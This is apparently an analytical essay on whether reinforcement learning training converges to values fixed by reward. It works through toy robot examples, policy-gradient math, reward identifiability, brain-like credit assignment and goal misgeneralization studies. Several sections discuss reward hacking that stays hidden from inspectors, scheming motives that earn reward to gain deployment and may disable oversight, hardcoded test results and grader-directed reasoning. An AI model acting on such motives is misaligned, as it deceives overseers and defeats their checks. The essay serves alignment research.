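The exponential factor is the same for both routes, so they keep their starting ratio of 2:1. With both weights set to 0.1, the four end points are as follows.

| Training rule | Left | Right | Back on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Natural policy gradient | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Either rule, with a bonus for randomness | 50% | 50% | 0.002% |
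| Either rule, with a penalty for leaving the starting policy | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.03% |

All four policies earn at least 99.9% of the maximum, but they clearly differ, contrary to premise 3. The first two rows have the same starting policy, reward and objective, and differ only in the learning rule. In the other two rows the objective includes more than the reward, and a defender of the convergence argument can correctly point out that the new objective has a single best policy, which every competent learner should find. But the penalty produces this agreement by making the starting policy part of the objective, so two robots with different starting policies would still end up with different habits under the same penalty. The bonus matters even when it is tiny, because the split stays at 50:50 as τ shrinks towards zero, whereas at exactly zero the robot goes left every time under the plain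 policy gradient.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same feedback loop and argue that training on expected reward inevitably concentrates on a few outcomes, whatever the optimization algorithm. The natural policy gradient is a counterexample, since it maximises the same expected reward and leaves the ratio unchanged. Their remedy is to divide the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In their test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard policy gradient method with a bonus for randomness still put most of its probability on one region, while the rescaled version covered all four. When rewards differ, however, a learner that follows this rule doesn't maximise reward even in the limit. For example, two solutions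 worth 0.8 and 1.0 would end up with probabilities of 44% and 56%.

A penalty for leaving the starting policy also has a drawback. With β at 0.3, the robot still puts the can back on the floor 17% of the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for a small language model. On a planning task, a penalty weight of 0.3 kept the variety of solutions about as high as in the starting policy, and the model solved 82.5% of the problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model solved only 20.7% within eight attempts at the same weight, compared with 81.6% for a method that instead rehearsed correct solutions from earlier in training.

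The penalty doesn't protect a slightly worse option either. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that nearly all the probability goes to the best strategy if the gap in reward between it and the next best is large enough compared with β. Suppose the right route earns 0.99 instead of 1. With β at 0.1, the ratio only moves from 2:1 to 2.2:1, but with β at 0.001 it becomes about 44,000:1. Their theorem doesn't apply to an exact tie, where the gap is zero and the ratio stays at 2:1 for any β.

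All this assumes that each action has its own score. In a network, actions share weights, so an update that favours one action also raises or lowers others. Huang and colleagues account for this by defining a strategy as a group of attempts that updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. If going left and going right share a circuit for carrying cans, their scores will partly rise together, and the three-action model will overstate how strongly they compete.

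### A cheat that pays better

In the second example, the alternatives earn different rewards. The robot has learned to clear the floor honestly, which works for 80% of cans because the rest have rolled out of reach, so honest work earns 0.8 on average. It could also tip a can out of the bin and drop it back in, which always works and earns 1.0, but it does this only with a small probability p.

The average reward is 0.8 + 0.2p, so the cheat has an advantage of 0.2(1 − p). Under the exact policy gradient its score rises at the rate 0.2p(1 − p), and the score for honest work falls at the same rate. The probability of cheating then follows

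dp/dt = 0.4 · p² · (1 − p)².

Solving this for the time until the robot cheats on half its attempts gives about 2.5/p, when the initial probability of cheating, p, is small. That is about 2,500 units of time if the robot initially cheats once in a thousand attempts, and about 2.5 million if it cheats once in a million. With a step size of 0.1, 2.5 million units would be 25 million steps.

Because of the square of p, the probability of cheating rises very unevenly. It takes half of the waiting time to go from one in a million to two in a million. After 90% of the time, the robot still cheats only once in 100,000 attempts, and an inspector who watched it for a day would probably see nothing wrong. In the last tenth of the time, the probability rises to one half. So a long record of honest behaviour under steady training is weak evidence that the behaviour has converged, at least for this rule.

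Under the natural policy gradient, the odds of cheating grow by a constant factor in each unit of time, and the wait is about 5 · ln(1/p). A robot that starts out cheating one time in a thousand takes 35 units, and one that starts at one in a million takes 69. That thousandfold drop in the starting rate doubles the wait, whereas under the plain rule it makes the wait a thousand times longer.

But the figure of 69 units applies to a rule that is given the advantage of cheating from the start. A robot that learns from its own attempts must first find the cheat by chance. If the probability is one in a million per attempt and the policy does not otherwise change, the robot will miss the cheat in all of 100,000 attempts about 90% of the time. In those cases, the reward has no influence on whether the robot learns to cheat, whichever learning rule it uses. Even if the robot does find the cheat,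 a single success raises the odds of cheating by only about 4% under the plain rule with a step size of 0.1.

For premises 2 and 3, the two examples suggest that, in general, training removes differences between learners that lower reward but may leave differences that don't affect it. How quickly it removes them depends on the learning rule and the starting policy.

In any training run of finite length, options with sufficiently close rewards are effectively tied. A defender of the convergence argument might reply that exact ties hardly ever occur outside textbooks, because any two ways of doing a job differ a little in speed or reliability, and that even a tiny difference in reward is decisive in the limit. The second example shows how long this can take. If the better option earns d more than the established one and starts at a small probability p, the plain policy gradient needs about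 1/(2dp) units of time to bring it to one half, and the natural gradient needs about ln(1/p)/d. For a difference of 0.001 and a starting probability of 1%, these times are about 50,000 and 4,600 units. Both go to infinity as d goes to zero.

The tie-breaking result also describes a limit, so opponents of the convergence argument who object that real training never gets near the limit can't rely on this result when the tie resolves slowly. Suppose the left route starts with probability 0.0501 and the right with 0.0500. The left route will eventually take all the probability, but the policy gradient needs more than three million units of time just to bring the ratio to 2:1. The robot will be earning practically the maximum reward long before then.

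### Chance and hidden motives

In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published toy models based on the same policy gradient rule. Its members want to know how much of a language model's character survives heavy reinforcement learning, and especially how much depends on habits from earlier training.

One of Geodesic's simulations starts with two actions that earn the same reward and are equally likely, and a third action that earns less. The exact gradient would keep the first two equally likely forever. Geodesic instead estimated the gradient from small groups of sampled attempts, as real training does, and repeated the simulation many times. In some runs the learner ended up mostly choosing one of the tied actions, and in others it mostly chose the other, depending on which it happened to sample early on. The results varied less between runs when the groups were larger and the steps smaller.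 So two learners with the same learning rule, reward and starting policy can finish with different policies.

They also simulated a model that can solve only 80% of its tasks honestly, so the honest solution was worth 0.8 and a cheat was worth 1.0. When the two started out equally likely, the exact gradient led to cheating. When cheating started out rare, the model first learned the honest solution and switched to the cheat only much later. Geodesic note that the exact gradient always leads to the cheat eventually. In sampled runs, some models learned to cheat because they drew the cheat a few times early on, even though the exact gradient would have kept them honest for that length of training from the same starting policy. A developer who relies on a good starting policy therefore needs a wider margin than the exact calculation suggests.

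The reward in these models depends only on the result. Geodesic's example is a model that completes coding tasks while expressing either happiness or distress. If the reward is the same either way, whichever emotion the model expresses more often at the start of reinforcement learning should become even more common.

Geodesic's most relevant model for premise 4 applies this to a learner that draws on three motives. An ineffective motive usually fails at the task, while an aligned and a misaligned motive succeed equally often in training. In new situations, the aligned motive still completes the task but the misaligned one does not. Because these two motives earn the same reward in training, they compete exactly as the two routes to the bin do. Geodesic ran the model from several starting mixtures, and the runs had identical success rates at every step of training. In new situations, only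 the run that started with more of the aligned motive than the misaligned one behaved well.

The office robot's numbers still apply if the left route stands for a motive of keeping the floor clean, the right route for a motive of getting presses, and putting the can back for having neither motive. In training, a clean floor and a press always come together. After training, the robot must choose between a clean floor with no press and a press with the rubbish still on the floor. A robot trained by the plain policy gradient never takes the press. One trained by the natural policy gradient takes it a third of the time, and one trained with the bonus for randomness takes it half the time. The robots earned practically the same reward in training but have different values in the sense of premise 4.

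The calculation assumes that the robot picks a motive afresh for each task and that what each motive does in a new situation is fixed in advance, so training can only change how often the robot uses each one. Small differences in reward could also break the tie, in either direction. Geodesic suggest that a scheming motive might sometimes lead the robot to defect during training and lose reward, in which case an honest motive could prevail from a much smaller initial share. Mistakes by human raters, which Ajeya Cotra points out, could instead help the press-seeking motive. If trainers press the button wrongly often enough to make this motive worth 0.01 more, its share grows from 5% to 50% in about 1,200 units of time under the plain policy gradient. Geodesic say that their toy models don't prove that large language models behave like this.

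Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris gave a more general account, the behavioral selection model, in December 2025. In this model, a pattern of thought does well if it leads to actions that cause training to keep that pattern. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that do well in this sense. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer wants power later, and earns reward now because that will get it deployed. A kludge is a mix of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test results directly into a program.

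If there is a single best way to behave in training, all three kinds will behave that way, including cheating wherever it pays off. So in the model, premises 1 to 3 can all hold while premise 4 fails. In deployment, a schemer may try to disable oversight, whereas the follow-up considers a kludge unlikely to pursue strategies very unlike anything in its training, even if it cheated just as often there. The follow-up also says that the model leaves out what an AI comes to want by reflecting on its aims or exchanging ideas with other AIs, and that reflection may be the main cause of its motives. If so, neither the reward nor the early course of training would determine what the system finally pursues.

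### Reading values off an optimal policy

There is a mathematical reason why reward-optimal behaviour says so little about motives. Suppose someone knows a robot's optimal policy exactly and wants to work out which reward function it maximises. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that there are always many answers. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, with zero for situations that end the episode, and add

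γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to s′. This changes the rewards without changing which policies are optimal, in any environment.

In the Q-learning example, the robot carried a can to the bin for no reward and then dropped it in for a reward of 1, with γ at 0.9. Let Φ be 1 when the robot is standing at the bin with a can and 0 otherwise. Carrying the can to the bin now earns 0.9, and dropping it in earns 1 − 1 = 0. One reward function pays only for the drop and the other pays only for getting there, and yet the same policy is optimal for both. (The altered reward also takes back a point if the robot walks away with the can, which is why it still drops it.)

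*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a policy that includes every optimal action in every situation narrows the reward down only to the set of all functions with those same optimal actions. This ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same, because every function in the set makes the same behaviour optimal.

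Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Suppose a kitchen cupboard contains cups half the time. One reward function gives 1 for opening it, whether or not there are cups inside. Another gives 2 if there are cups and 0 if there aren't. Both average 1, so a robot that maximises either one will open the cupboard whenever the alternative earns less than 1. Now move the robot to an office where the cupboard is always empty and the alternative earns 0.5. A robot with the first reward function will still open the cupboard, but a robot with the second will choose the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if some actions have different consequences in the new environment, behaviour in the old one places essentially no limit on how the inferred reward values those actions in the new one. The theorem applies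 to rewards that can depend on what happens next, as in the cupboard example.

These results concern what an observer can infer from behaviour, and they don't show that trained networks contain any reward function. They do count against the inference from "this policy is optimal" to "this agent values what the trainer rewarded". A defender of the convergence argument still has a reply, because Skalse and colleagues suggest that observing behaviour in several environments would reduce the ambiguity. For example, watching the robot work with both full and empty cupboards would show which of the two reward functions fits its behaviour.

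### More varied training

Geodesic's models contain a single task, so they can't show how varied training affects a tie between motives. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 blog post, examines this question, and its results favour the convergence argument.

The post sorts a model's attempts at a task into two kinds. In some, the model reasons about how to get reward and then acts on that. The post calls this reward-seeking, so the term refers to how a model thinks, whereas Turner's "reward optimizer" refers to what an agent chooses. In the remaining attempts the model relies on habits that fit the particular task. Its expected reward is

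p · (skill when reward-seeking) + (1 − p) · (skill when not),

where p is the probability of reward-seeking. Training can change p and both skills, and each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. Either skill can in principle become perfect. The two ways of working therefore tie in the end, and what happens before the tie decides between them.

With one task, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start out better than the task-specific habits and take over before they catch up, or it can start out no better but improve much faster. With many tasks, transfer can also help it. If reasoning about the grader on one task makes the model more likely to do so on others, and better at it, then each additional task strengthens reward-seeking, while habits that suit only one task don't benefit. With enough tasks, reward-seeking wins even from a very low starting probability. The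 number of tasks needed rises as the starting probability falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

A simplified calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose reward-seeking starts with an advantage of 0.2, which shrinks by a tenth per unit of time as the model learns task-specific habits, and N tasks all reinforce one shared tendency to reason about reward. If p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, then under the exact policy gradient 1/p can fall by at most about N × 0.2/0.1 = 2N before the advantage disappears. Reward-seeking takes over only if 2N exceeds the starting value of 1/p. This requires about 500 tasks if the model initially reasons about reward once in a thousand attempts, and 500,000 if it does so once in a million. With fewer tasks, the model learns its habits before reward-seeking can take over, and reward-seeking stays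 rare permanently, although longer training on more tasks would have made it dominant.

In the post's simulations, tasks differ in how similar they are, how quickly the model learns them, and how often it reasons about reward at first. The simulations cover up to 10,000 tasks and show the same pattern, provided that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. If thinking about the grader doesn't help, or if what a model learns about one grader is useless with the next, more varied tasks don't promote reward-seeking.

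The post lists other assumptions that it calls possibly unrealistic: every attempt is either wholly reward-seeking or not at all, the effects of different tasks add up, and getting better at a task in one kind of attempt doesn't make the model better at it in the other. A footnote relaxes the last assumption by letting skill at the task also benefit the reward-seeking attempts, and reward-seeking then wins more easily.

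One commenter on the post objected that the argument ignores how much complexity reward-seeking adds to the model. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on skills the model needs anyway, it adds complexity, and training might never favour it. But if it replaces thousands of separate habits with a single simple one, the model should arrive at it from any starting point. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. This is a serious problem for the conclusion, because the mathematics favours anything that helps on every task. The post acknowledges in a footnote that much the same could be said of seeking power. An honest wish to do what the user asked might also qualify, unless the graders regularly reward something else.

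A different commenter doubted that models with task-specific motives must learn more slowly, since a narrow interest in a task may make the best strategies for it easier to notice. The post's author explained in the comments that they had meant to contrast taking actions that lead to high reward with thinking about the grading process and then optimizing for it. Another commenter replied that this conflated whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. A model could plan ahead carefully to satisfy a badly written reward function without ever thinking of tampering with the grader.

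The post gives the convergence argument a mechanism for Cotra's claim that diverse training favours agents that pursue reward directly. But it also makes the claim depend on quantities that nobody had measured, such as how well reward-seeking transfers and how common it is when training begins. The author expects that extracting these quantities from existing training runs would be hopeless, and instead proposes simple, controlled experiments with language models. Researchers would set the starting probability and the difference in skill, train on one task and then on many, and check whether reward-seeking needs a smaller initial advantage to prevail when there are more tasks.

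## Whether the credit assignment rule changes the end point

The robots in the calculated examples followed the true slope of the expected reward, or a rescaled version of it. A brain may be unable to compute that slope. One way to find out where a different rule leads is to look for its resting points, which are the settings of the weights at which its average update is zero. A resting point is stable if the average update pushes the weights back after a small disturbance. If a brain-like rule and backpropagation have the same stable resting points, the convergence argument can still hold despite the difference between the rules. Otherwise, longer training may bring the two learners to different weights and keep them there.

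### Rules that are right on average

A learner can estimate the slope without backpropagation by shaking its weights. Suppose the robot adds a small random number ξ to every weight, tries the task, and compares the reward with what it gets without the noise. It then changes each weight by

Δw = (η/σ²) · (R(w + ξ) − R(w)) · ξ,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The noise in the other weights also affects the reward, but those effects average to zero. For small noise, the average update is therefore η times the slope that backpropagation would compute. The same method works if the robot adds noise to the activity of its neurons, and the basic policy gradient works because the choice of actions is itself random. All these rules share the resting points of the true gradient, so the convergence argument is at its strongest here.

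Learning this way is slow. With n weights and one noisy trial per update, the squared length of the estimated slope is on average n + 2 times that of the true slope. To stop the noise from undoing the gains, the robot has to take steps about n times smaller, so with a million weights it needs roughly a million times as many steps. If the noise is added to the neurons instead, the factor is about a thousand for 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each. The review *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) suggests that brains may learn by this kind of probing and reinforcing instead of copying backpropagation.

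A rule can also be both local and exact. Networks of adjustable resistors can learn by comparing two states of the circuit, one left alone and one with its outputs nudged. Each resistor adjusts based only on the voltage across it in the two states. In the limit of tiny nudges, one such rule, equilibrium propagation, follows the true gradient of the error. Another, coupled learning, distorts the error by a factor that depends on the circuit, but it still stops changing the resistors wherever the outputs are correct.

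Learning rules with the same resting points can still stop at different ones, because a circuit with more resistors than outputs has a continuum of correct settings. Dangol (2026), in *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers*, simulated where on that continuum each rule stops. In circuits with two outputs, the functions learned by equilibrium propagation and coupled learning differed by a median of 0.002%, and a third rule differed from both by about 0.1%. Starting the same rule from different random proportions between the resistors produced a spread of about 16%.

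The overall scale of the starting values had no effect when every component was trainable. When four components were fixed, rescaling the starting values changed the learned function by a median of 8% or 12%, depending on the type of component. These were small simulated circuits that learned from target outputs, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents that learn from reward, but they show that the starting point can matter far more than the credit assignment rule.

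### Rules that are wrong on average

Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forwards. It is unclear how a brain would access those strengths, so some models send the errors back through fixed random connections instead, which can change the point where training converges.

Suppose one neuron with activity w drives the robot's two wheels equally, but the left wheel should turn at speed 1 and the right at speed 0. The squared error (1 − w)² + w² is smallest at w = 0.5. Backpropagation gives the two errors equal weight and stops there. Random feedback connections of strength 3 and 1 give an update proportional to 3(1 − w) + (0 − w), which is zero at w = 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, this update raises w even though the error increases, and more training keeps w at 0.75.

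If each wheel had its own neuron, both errors could be zero, and either rule would stop there. Spare capacity can therefore remove the effect of a biased rule. Also, if a rule's average update always stays within 90 degrees of the true slope, the rule can stop only where that slope is zero. A defender of the convergence argument can reasonably hope that large networks often meet one of these conditions, but neither is guaranteed.

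Purely local rules may leave a larger gap. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) used a rule based on correlations between neurons to train networks to recognise images, including handwritten digits. A small gap in performance remained even when the output layer was trained by backpropagation. The paper attributes this to such rules favouring the central pixels that many digits share over the edges that tell digits apart.

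Two rules can also share a resting point that is stable under only one of them. *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compared exact gradients with three biologically plausible approximations in recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself over time. Training accuracy was mostly similar on three tasks, but the approximate rules did worse on new data, varied more between runs and ended in narrower minima of the error.

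Liu and colleagues explain this with a bound for a simplified case in which training error reaches zero. With step size η, training on exact gradients can settle only where the greatest curvature is below 1/η, because steps overshoot where the curvature is higher. Training with an approximate update that covers only a fraction ρ of the true slope can settle where the curvature is up to 1/(ρη), which is four times as high when ρ is a quarter. By the same formula, a larger step size would lower this limit, so part of the difference comes from step size and not from the credit assignment rule.

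### A memory that fades before the reward

Delayed rewards create a more serious bias. Suppose that in each episode the robot chooses either to drop a can into the nearest bin for an immediate reward of 1 or to take a full bag to the basement for a reward of 3 that arrives ten steps later. Each choice leaves a trace at the connections that produced it, and the trace fades with a time constant of five steps, so exp(−k/5) of it remains after k steps. The robot strengthens each choice by the reward times the remaining trace, and it has no learned estimate of future reward.

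When the basement reward arrives, 13.5% of the trace is left, so the choice gets credit of 3 × 0.135 = 0.41. The nearest bin gets credit of 1. If p is the probability of choosing the basement, the average update to its score is proportional to

p(1 − p)(0.41 − 1),

which is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The true slope is p(1 − p)(3 − 1), which is always positive. The robot will therefore settle on the reward of 1, however long it trains. Even if it starts out choosing the basement 99% of the time, the choice falls to even odds after about 91 units of training time.

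The robot in this example has converged, but on an objective that discounts delayed rewards more heavily, where each step of delay reduces a reward by 18%. That discounting comes from the trace, not from the trainer's reward. A robot with a time constant of ten steps would credit the basement with 1.10 and make the opposite choice. Predicting what these robots will do therefore requires knowing how each of them assigns credit.

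A learned value function can repair the problem. The robot now keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come in each situation and computes a prediction error at every step,

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the next situation. It uses δ both to correct V(s) and to strengthen recent choices. As in Q-learning, value spreads backwards from the reward over repeated trips, and the surprise moves back with it. Eventually the surprise comes as soon as the robot sets out, while the trace of its choice is still fresh. The comparison is then between 3 and 1, and the basement wins.

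If the trip has ten situations, V starts at zero, and each visit moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its new target, the estimate for the first situation exceeds 1 only after 85 trips. The robot has to keep making the trip until then, even though its immediate experience favours the nearest bin.

On the standard account, dopamine carries this prediction error in the brain. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, measured dopamine in mice that were learning to report an image's position for a water reward. In the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in learning actions, dopamine at first rose mostly after rewarded outcomes. As training went on, it responded more to the image and less to the water. It also dipped briefly when a wrong choice brought no water. A learned value function would produce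 the same pattern, so animals probably have at least part of the repair.

### Locking on by chance

A resting point is defined by the average update, but a learner goes through one particular sequence of updates. The baseline is the number b that the policy gradient subtracts from each reward. It doesn't have to be the average reward, because subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged. Engineers mostly saw the choice of baseline as a way to reduce noise.

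Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a baseline can do more than reduce variance. They used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, on a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, even the reward of 0 counts as 1 more than expected, so choosing the worse action makes it more likely. Of 100 simulated runs, 5%, 14% or 22% ended on the worse action, with larger step sizes giving higher percentages.

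A learner that starts at even odds with a step size of 0.5 has about a 24% chance of never trying the better action, even though its average update always favours that action. When the better action's probability has fallen to one in a thousand, choosing it would raise its score by 2,000 times the step size, while choosing the worse action lowers that score by about one step size. On average, the score rises by one step size. A growing share of this average comes from an event that may never happen. The trap is therefore not a resting point of the average update, so a list of resting points would not include it.

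To rule out noise as the explanation, Chung and colleagues compared baselines that give exactly the same variance. In a choice between rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they moved the least noisy baseline up or down by 0.5. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs got stuck on the action worth 0.7. With the higher one, every run reached the best action. They also proved that in some three-way choices the least noisy baseline can trap a learner permanently, while a noisier one leads to the best action with certainty. In a larger test with a simulated agent in a grid of four rooms, the lowest baseline left the agent unable to reach any goal.

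Sampling complicates the defence of fast learning rules. With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient avoids the very long delays of the plain one, but with sampled gradients it can commit too early to a worse action. Chung and colleagues proved that the plain policy gradient eventually reaches the better of two actions, but in practice it too may stay near the worse one for a long time. A learner can also avoid committing too early by sampling every action often enough, regardless of the probabilities its current policy assigns.

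The most common baseline is the expected reward under the current policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that with this baseline the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy even when each update uses a single sample. The noise remains unbounded, but the updates become less aggressive. But a real agent has to learn its expected reward, and if its estimate starts too low, it will temporarily reinforce almost any action it takes.

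Baselines can also create bad resting points when the steps are large. *RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single-layer network that makes a series of left-or-right decisions and receives a reward if all of them are correct and a penalty otherwise. Subtracting a fixed baseline from a reward of 1 or 0 has the same effect, because failure then counts as negative. The learning rule is a simplified policy gradient and the decisions don't affect later inputs, so the network's average progress can be solved exactly for large networks.

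With 13 decisions, a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.3 and weights of fixed total length, the equations have two stable resting points. A network that starts with less than about 61% of its decisions correct ends at about 52%, and one that starts above 61% ends at about 91%. An untrained network starts at chance, 50%, so it ends at about 52%. Early in training, nearly every episode ends in a penalty, and the random push from the penalties outweighs the rare signal from success. Without the penalty, the network always reaches about 91%, after a long initial plateau.

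Patel and colleagues found that smaller networks sometimes escape the bad point through chance fluctuations, and that shorter episodes narrow the range of penalties that create it. In this example, halving the step size also removes the bad point. That supports the convergence argument in its pure form, where steps shrink towards zero, but engineers train networks with steps of finite size, and animals learn that way too.

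### Estimates that cannot all be right

The value function made up for the fading trace because the robot could store a correct estimate for every situation. Most real tasks have too many situations for that, so the network has to generalise. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) studies the case where the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the policy doesn't change. The estimates still converge with probability 1. But if the features can't represent the true values, the limit depends on how often the learner visits each situation and on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how long its traces last.

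For example, suppose the robot walks through the hall and then the kitchen, and gets a reward of 1 at the end. Both places are worth 1. But its network has only one weight w, and values the hall at w and the kitchen at 2w. With λ = 0, only the current situation gets credit for a surprise. The surprise is 2w − w in the hall and 1 − 2w in the kitchen, where the weight counts double. The average update is zero when

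w + 2(1 − 2w) = 0,

so w is 2/3. With λ = 1, the traces don't fade during the walk, and the robot minimises the squared error (1 − w)² + (1 − 2w)², which gives w = 0.6. If the robot can choose between the hall and some other job worth 0.63, it will choose the hall in one case and the other job in the other. The rewards and visits were the same, and infinite training leaves the disagreement in place.

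The conference version of the work, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, also states that every λ leads to the true values if the features can represent them. Otherwise, the error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9, that factor is 10 at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = 1. This guarantee does not hold if the learner trains on situations in different proportions from those it would meet by acting. The estimates may then grow without limit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed an example with nonlinear function approximation in which the estimates grow without limit even when the proportions match.

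Their theorem assumes a fixed policy, whereas a robot that acts on its estimates changes what it visits. Suppose it has a single value estimate for all cupboards, and opening one with cups gives a reward of 1. Cupboards in the kitchen are full 80% of the time and those in the corridor 20%. If the estimate is above 0.5, the robot searches the kitchen, and the estimate settles at 0.8. If it is below 0.5, the robot does other work and mostly opens cupboards it passes in the corridor. Even if 5% of the cupboards it opens are in the kitchen, the estimate settles at 0.23. Each estimate leads the robot to open cupboards that keep the estimate where it is, and a little exploration, even if it never stops, isn't enough to change this as it would be for a learner with a separate entry for each cupboard.

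### The brain's own rule

Neuroscientists call Δw = η · δ · e a three-factor rule. The activity of the sending and receiving neurons leaves the trace e, and a chemical signal such as dopamine supplies δ. If the trace records random departures from a neuron's usual activity, the rule can work like the probing described above and be right on average, but if it records activity alone, some credit can go to the wrong neurons.

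Dopamine also doesn't seem to be one general prediction error. Some of the mice that Liebana and colleagues trained had learned to use the image on only one side of the screen. They still chose correctly when the image was on the other side, but dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum barely responded to that image. The signal apparently reflected only the predictions a mouse based on seeing an image, not what it inferred when the image it used was absent. In the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum, dopamine hardly responded to reward even at the start of training.

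Liebana and colleagues reproduced these results with a deep network in which separate error signals train separate sets of connections. According to the commentary *Dopamine as a teaching signal*, this network slows near saddle points, resting points that are stable in some directions and unstable in others. A learner can stay near one for a long time before moving on, so a plateau in performance doesn't prove that learning has finished.

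It is still an open question how the brain assigns credit through many layers of neurons and over long periods. Engineers train recurrent networks by storing the whole sequence of past activity and running backpropagation through it in reverse. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, calls this the least biologically plausible part of backpropagation, because brains don't appear to keep and replay such a complete record. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) found that most theories of how synapses ought to change address credit across neurons but not across time. Some newer proposals approximate credit assignment across time, but nobody knows whether the brain uses any of them.

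Comparisons with brain scans have not settled the question. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) trained the same image network with four rules and compared its internal activity with human scans. In an area that responds to objects, networks trained with three of the rules, including backpropagation, matched the scans better than an untrained network did, and the three showed no detectable difference. In the first visual area, random feedback gave the worst match. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning* (2026) found that training reduced the match with early visual areas under every rule, most of all under backpropagation. The rule can therefore affect a network's internal representations, but these networks only sorted images, so the results don't show whether it affects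 what a network pursues.

### A learner that judges its own thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, has a more specific account of how credit assignment could shape values. In *intro to brain like agi safety series just finished*, he compares such a system to model-based reinforcement learning with an actor and a critic. The actor uses a model of the world to propose actions, and the critic is a learned value function. Byrnes's critic makes several predictions at once instead of producing the usual single number.

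On Byrnes's account, one part of the brain generates thoughts, including plans, and learned "thought assessors" predict what each thought will lead to. A largely innate part of the brain uses those predictions to keep or drop the thought. For example, someone who has enjoyed a cake will later find the thought of cake appealing. A plan to buy one contains that thought, so it gets a high rating during planning, even though the reward is hours away. This is the same repair that sent the robot to the basement, applied to thoughts instead of places. Byrnes presents this as his own view, not a consensus among neuroscientists.

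Like a network trained by policy gradients, a robot built this way could correctly predict that pressing the button produces reward and still not press it. Its assessors were trained on cans and bins, so they may give the thought of pressing the button a low rating. A new plan's rating depends on which familiar thoughts it contains and how much credit those thoughts received earlier. Pressing the button repeatedly would change the ratings, but a robot that drops every plan with a low rating will seldom press it. If its designers included a general idea of reward among the things the assessors recognise, the robot might favour the button as soon as it could predict what the button does.

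## Experiments with small networks and game-playing agents

Nobody has built a robot like Byrnes's, but researchers have trained thousands of small agents and networks with the same objective under different conditions. Sometimes they changed the order of the data or how often the learner reused its early experience. Often they changed only the random seed, the number a program uses to generate random values such as the starting weights. If the convergence argument describes real training, the trained learners should behave alike, even in situations they didn't encounter during training.

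### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents became good at finishing these levels. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what the trainer rewarded.

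During training, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. Premise 4 therefore fails if a policy is defined only on the training levels, and premise 3 fails if it is defined on every level the agent could meet. But the result is weak evidence of path dependence, because the agents learned the same wrong goal with several different seeds. Going right was apparently easier for this kind of network to learn than getting the coin.

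The agents used PPO, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward. Langosco and colleagues tested the two parts separately by letting agents walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Yet the actor walked on through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards. They have different jobs, so this isn't a clean comparison of credit assignment rules, but an agent that chose its moves by the critic's estimates should have stayed at the wall.

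Another of their games rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so agents needed every key to get the most reward. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

In a maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a simpler maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents again strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line while others preferred the gem. With a black background, agents choosing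 between a red line and a green one split about evenly.

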